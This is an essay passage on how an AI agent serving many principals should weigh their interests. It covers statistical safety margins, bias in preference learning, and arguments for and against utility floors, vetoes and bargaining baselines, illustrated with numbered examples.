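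The right margin depends on how much data the designer has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a candidate model, then tests it using a standard statistical bound on its average harm. Suppose a designer tests Ana and Ben's agent in the same way on 100 tasks, and Ben's utility has a standard deviation of 3 across tasks. To be 95 percent confident that his true average is at least 4, the designer needs a measured average of about 4.5. With 400 tasks, about 4.25 is enough, so four times the data halves the margin. Here that saves only 0.08 of the total.

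Each additional principal adds another chance of error, so *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the permitted failure probability among all its estimates. With 100 principals and the same 95 percent confidence that no floor fails, each principal needs about twice the margin that Ben needs alone. The paper's margins cover both sampling error and the bias from inferring amounts from yes-or-no answers. Feedback on more situations shrinks only the part for sampling error.

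These tests also depend on a model of what people want. The 2025 method measures harm with a learned model, so its guarantee covers only that model's scores. If the learned model is biased, collecting more test data does not correct the bias and makes the designer more confident in a wrong estimate. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions after deployment as in the test data.

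*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes one such bias in the standard method of learning from comparisons. Suppose 70 percent of users gain 1 from a new feature and 30 percent lose 10, so the average effect is −2.3. Someone who loses 10 rejects the feature only slightly more often than someone who loses 5, because both reject it almost every time. About 51 percent of answers therefore favor the feature, and the standard method estimates an average gain of about 0.05. A floor checked against that estimate would appear to be met even though 30 percent of users are much worse off.

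Aouad and colleagues propose learning only from which option the majority prefers. In simulations with artificial users modeled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. Their proof assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. That isn't true in this example, where the majority favors the feature, so their method would approve it too. Even a perfect estimate of the average would show that the feature does harm overall but not whom it harms. To check a floor for each person, the designer needs to know which answers came from the same person and how strongly that person feels.

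## Should a fallback limit what is done for the others?

A designer who can enforce a floor still has to decide whether the principals should have one. Suppose an agent has 1,001 principals and can either do nothing or follow a policy that leaves one of them, Leo, 1 unit worse off and each of the others 10 units better off. The units are comparable, and everyone's fallback is what they get if the agent does nothing.

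| Rule | What the agent does | Leo's gain | Each other principal's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Follows the policy | −1 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Hard floor | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor with the smallest sufficient payment | Follows the policy, and the others pay Leo 0.001 each | 0 | 9.999 | 9,999 |
| Floor with equal shares of the surplus | Follows the policy, and the others pay Leo 0.011 each | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9,999 |

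An agent maximizing a weighted sum would follow the policy even if Leo had 9,000 times as much weight as anyone else. A hard floor rules out even a small chance of following the policy, because any chance lowers Leo's expected utility. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore also leave everyone at the fallback. If the principals can pay one another, both solutions split the surplus equally, so Leo receives almost 11 units for accepting a loss of 1.

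### Consent

Floors make most sense if the agent acts under an agreement, because nobody has to accept an agreement that makes them worse off. Marcus Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* distinguishes bargaining from social choice on this basis. Bargaining problems usually involve two or three people who must all consent, while social choice problems usually involve whole societies, which can act without unanimity. Mathematically the two are equivalent, since we can turn any bargaining solution into a social choice rule by setting the status quo to an outcome that is as bad as possible for everyone.

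A designer therefore can't determine from the mathematics which kind of problem an agent faces. Ana and Ben, who chose to share an agent, look like bargainers. Leo and his thousand fellow principals look more like a town deciding where to put a road, and few people think every resident should be able to veto the route.

Leo might have consented before he knew he would be the loser, because anyone with an equal chance of being each of the 1,001 principals would expect to gain 9.99 from the policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports Ronald Dworkin's standard objection that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement at all. Some defenders reply that the imagined contract is only a thought experiment for working out what rationality requires. That reply may give a good reason to follow the policy, but the reason no longer depends on Leo's consent.

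### Exit

Principals who expect to lose can also refuse to take part, as hospitals did when they withheld patients from kidney exchanges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar practical argument about AI. They consider it politically infeasible to build a system that impartially optimizes everyone's preferences, because no developer with a realistic chance of building one has the incentive to. Self-interested parties are more likely to support a system that benefits all of them.

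This argument doesn't require any moral view about fallbacks. Suppose the agent's other work is worth 50,000 units and would stop if Leo left. The policy adds 9,999 units, so even a designer who cares only about the total should follow it only if the chance that it makes Leo leave is below about one in five.

If the agent can carry on without Leo, the argument mostly fails, because the others lose nothing when he leaves. Being able to leave therefore protects principals only as much as the others need them. Critics raise the same problem for moral theories based on mutual advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such theories risk excluding severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, because each party must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to disrupt cooperation.

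### Using people as means

An argument for giving everyone a floor has to cover people who can't leave. One candidate is Kant's principle that we should never treat a person merely as a means. Philosophers in this tradition hold that respecting people requires moral principles that we can justify to each of them. If the agent follows the policy, Leo gets nothing in return, and the only justification we can give him is that other people gained.

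That justification is fairly good here. If the agent does nothing, each of the thousand others can complain of missing out on 10 units so that Leo wouldn't lose 1. None of them has to add anyone else's complaint to their own.

The Kantian objection is much more persuasive in the earlier example with 53 principals, where 52 each got one extra unit and the last ended up 50 below the fallback. None of the 52 had a complaint nearly as large as the loser's. Concern for each individual therefore supports a limit on severe losses better than a ban on all losses.

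It can also support vetoes over particular things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a language model that reproduces their work, even if most users would enjoy the stories it generates. Such a veto protects a specific claim, unlike a floor, which protects a principal's level of utility regardless of how they obtained it.

### What floors reward

Suppose Leo's 1 unit is the profit from dumping waste into a river that the others drink from. A floor at the status quo entitles him to keep dumping until they pay him to stop.

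The philosopher John Rawls made a related objection to mutual advantage as a standard of justice. In passages discussed in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025), he argued that fair terms must not reflect bargaining advantages built up through social and historical accident. He therefore measured gains from an equal division instead of from what people happen to own.

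Floors also let a principal gain by making threats. Suppose Ana finds a way to cut Ben's fallback from 4 to 2 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution then moves from (7.25, 5.3) to (8, 5). If the agent maximizes the plain sum within the floors, the outcome moves from (9.33, 4) to (12, 2). Ana gains in both cases without carrying out the threat, but she would gain nothing from it if the agent used fixed weights.

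*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a proposed rule under which the division of gains depends on how each coalition would do in an imaginary contest, where it tries to maximize its own utility minus its opponents'. This gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting the others, purely to influence the negotiations.

Vetoes rule out more policies as the number of principals grows. Suppose each policy has a 0.1 percent chance of harming any given principal, independently of the others. With two principals, about 99.8 percent of policies harm nobody. With 1,001 principals, only about 37 percent harm nobody, so without compensation a floor on every decision would rule out most policies.

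### A fairness argument for the veto

Cheung, Mariotti and Veneziani (2024), in *The Hard Problem and the Tyranny of the Loser*, study choices like Leo's, where every alternative to the status quo helps some people and harms others. One example is climate policy, since future generations can't compensate people alive today. They find it plausible that huge gains for many should sometimes outweigh a tiny loss for one person. But they prove that any such compromise violates a condition they call expansion solidarity, which requires that nobody become worse off when new options appear that improve on every efficient option except the status quo.

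Leo's case shows how the proof works:

1. Suppose the agent compromises by following the policy half the time. Leo loses 0.5 and the others gain 5 each.
2. An improved policy appears, which still costs Leo 1 but gives the others 20 each. By expansion solidarity, the others must still gain at least 5 each. That requires a loss of at least 0.25 for Leo.
3. Now suppose the agent had started with only a small version of the original policy, which costs Leo 0.1 and gives the others 1 each. Leo could then lose no more than 0.1.
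4. The improved policy is an improvement on the small version too, so its arrival mustn't make Leo worse off. But his loss would rise from at most 0.1 to at least 0.25, which is a contradiction.

The same contradiction arises no matter how rarely the agent follows the original policy, so the agent can satisfy the condition only by never following that policy. *The Hard Problem and the Tyranny of the Losers*, a version published in 2026, adds that the veto holds no matter how extreme the inequalities are, so it would protect Leo even if he were by far the richest of the 1,001.

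Expansion solidarity is demanding in the last step, though Cheung and colleagues call it a relatively weak condition. Leo's loss rises there because the gain available to each of the others has risen from 1 to 20. Anyone who thinks larger benefits can justify larger sacrifices has a reason to reject the condition in that step, and can then accept a compromise without contradiction.

### Slug versus galaxy

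Some principals have far more power than others. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Gains from trade* describes a negotiation between the New Republic, which controls a galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. If we scale each side's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best and maximize the sum, the slug gets a sizeable share of the galaxy's production, which the New Republic would never accept.

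Armstrong proposes a different scale, on which 0 is the status quo and 1 is what a party would get by controlling all of the other's decisions. The New Republic could gain at most one leaf, so one leaf counts as a full unit for it. The slug could gain a galaxy's worth of leaves, so each leaf counts for almost nothing on its scale. Adding up these scaled utilities gives the New Republic nearly all the weight.

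Armstrong's rule has no floors. If the best available outcome is worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other, the agent chooses it. Armstrong argues that people who don't know which party they will be should accept this, because equal chances of 1/2 and −1/4 average 1/8, while a floor would leave them with 0.

He adds that a party can never lose more than the most it could have gained. For the New Republic, that limits the loss to one leaf. The slug's limit is a galaxy's worth of leaves, which doesn't protect an animal that owns only one. If both parties simply want leaves, the agent takes the slug's leaf and gives it to the New Republic.

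Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that a tiny difference in wealth can have the same effect. Suppose Alice owns 101 units of a resource, Carol owns 100, and each values every unit equally. Alice could gain at most 100 by controlling Carol, and Carol could gain at most 101 by controlling Alice. Each unit therefore counts slightly more for Alice, and the agent gives her everything. Another commenter noted that Alice would refuse a gift of 1 unit for herself and 3 for Carol, because Carol would then be richer and the agent would give her everything instead.

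With two principals, the relative utilitarian solution avoids this because it measures the most each person can gain without pushing the other below their floor. Armstrong instead measures the gain from complete control, which can include taking everything the other party has.

Armstrong's argument also depends on how little the parties know. Wei Dai described an Alice who is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing, so she risks everything she owns for a chance of a small gain. Armstrong agreed that she would prefer a rule with floors, and said he had assumed maximum ignorance about whom one might meet. Most principals know roughly whether they are in the slug's position or the New Republic's. A floor lets the slug keep its leaf and takes nothing from the New Republic, so both could agree to it, but it leaves the inequality as it was.

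### Compromises

One compromise is to set floors at a fair baseline instead of the status quo. Suppose Leo starts with 100 units and the others start with 10 each. Equal division would give everyone about 10.1. The policy leaves Leo with 99, so a floor at equal division doesn't block it. If everyone instead starts with 10, equal division is the same as the status quo, so Leo can again veto the policy.

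The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a different baseline, under which people keep what they have unless they got it by making others worse off. Then Leo could no longer demand payment to stop polluting, and Ana would gain nothing by threatening Ben.

Even so, people can disagree about which baseline to use. According to Viminitz's *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), Gauthier's baseline is how the parties would have fared if they had never met, while Viminitz's is how they would fare if they failed to agree. If Leo's factory is upstream of the others, their water is clean under Gauthier's baseline and dirty under Viminitz's, so the choice of baseline determines who has to pay.

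A fair baseline answers the objection about unjust starting positions, but it still gives a veto to anyone who has no more than the baseline. It also weakens the practical case for floors, because Leo won't stay for a guarantee of 10.1 units if he can leave with 100.

Another compromise is to permit a limited loss. If Leo may lose up to 0.1, the agent can follow the policy 10 percent of the time, for an expected total gain of 999.9. If he may lose 1, it can follow the policy every time. This removes the veto over large gains but still measures losses from the status quo. Small losses can accumulate, so the limit has to apply to Leo's total loss across all decisions. He will still have a reason to leave unless he would lose more by leaving than by staying.

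Maximizing the sum within the floors keeps everyone's consent and avoids the extra loss from the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. But it doesn't address the objections to vetoes or to the status quo, so Leo's agent still does nothing. It also requires the principals' utilities to be in comparable units.

Pivato proves that people who expect to take each role equally often would prefer this rule to any other that respects the floors. But they may want a different rule once they know their roles, so they would have to commit irrevocably beforehand. Pivato notes this problem when he extends the argument to rescaled utilities, and it arises here too. If people can bind themselves in advance, however, the same reasoning favors dropping the floors, because the plain sum never gives a lower total. The argument supports floors only if people can commit to a way of sharing gains but not to accepting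 losses.

Rawls considered a version he called restricted utility, in which society maximizes average utility as long as the least advantaged stay above a suitable social minimum. If the minimum is 5 and everyone starts with 10, the policy goes ahead and Leo ends up with 9. This floor removes much of the objection to vetoes and no longer protects whatever people happen to have. Rawls still preferred to make the least advantaged as well off as possible, because restricted utility lets the better off gain at their expense. Someone well above the minimum may also do better by leaving.

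### Facts and values

Some disagreements about Leo's floor are about facts, such as whether he will leave, whether the agent needs him, whether the others can pay him and whether the same people keep losing. Suppose 1,001 similar policies come up and each principal loses once. If the agent follows them all, each gains 9,999 units overall. A floor on each policy would block all of them, while a floor on the whole series would allow them all. If Leo loses every time, he ends up 1,001 units below his fallback. A designer can investigate these questions by checking how often principals opt out, what they lose by leaving and who lost in past decisions.

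Whether Leo's starting position deserves protection is a question of value. We can separate it from the question about exit by supposing that he can't leave. People who would then drop his floor were relying on a prediction about his behavior. Those who would keep it may think that he is entitled to what he has, or that nobody should bear a loss without agreeing to it. If Leo stole his holdings, that would undermine the claim about entitlement but not necessarily the one about agreement.

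Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who can't agree on a shared AI system can often run their own, provided that those systems do little harm to others. They then lose only the benefit they could have gained by cooperating. In Leo's case that benefit is 9,999 units. Even perfect information about what he would do can't settle whether that benefit justifies imposing a loss of 1 on him without his consent.
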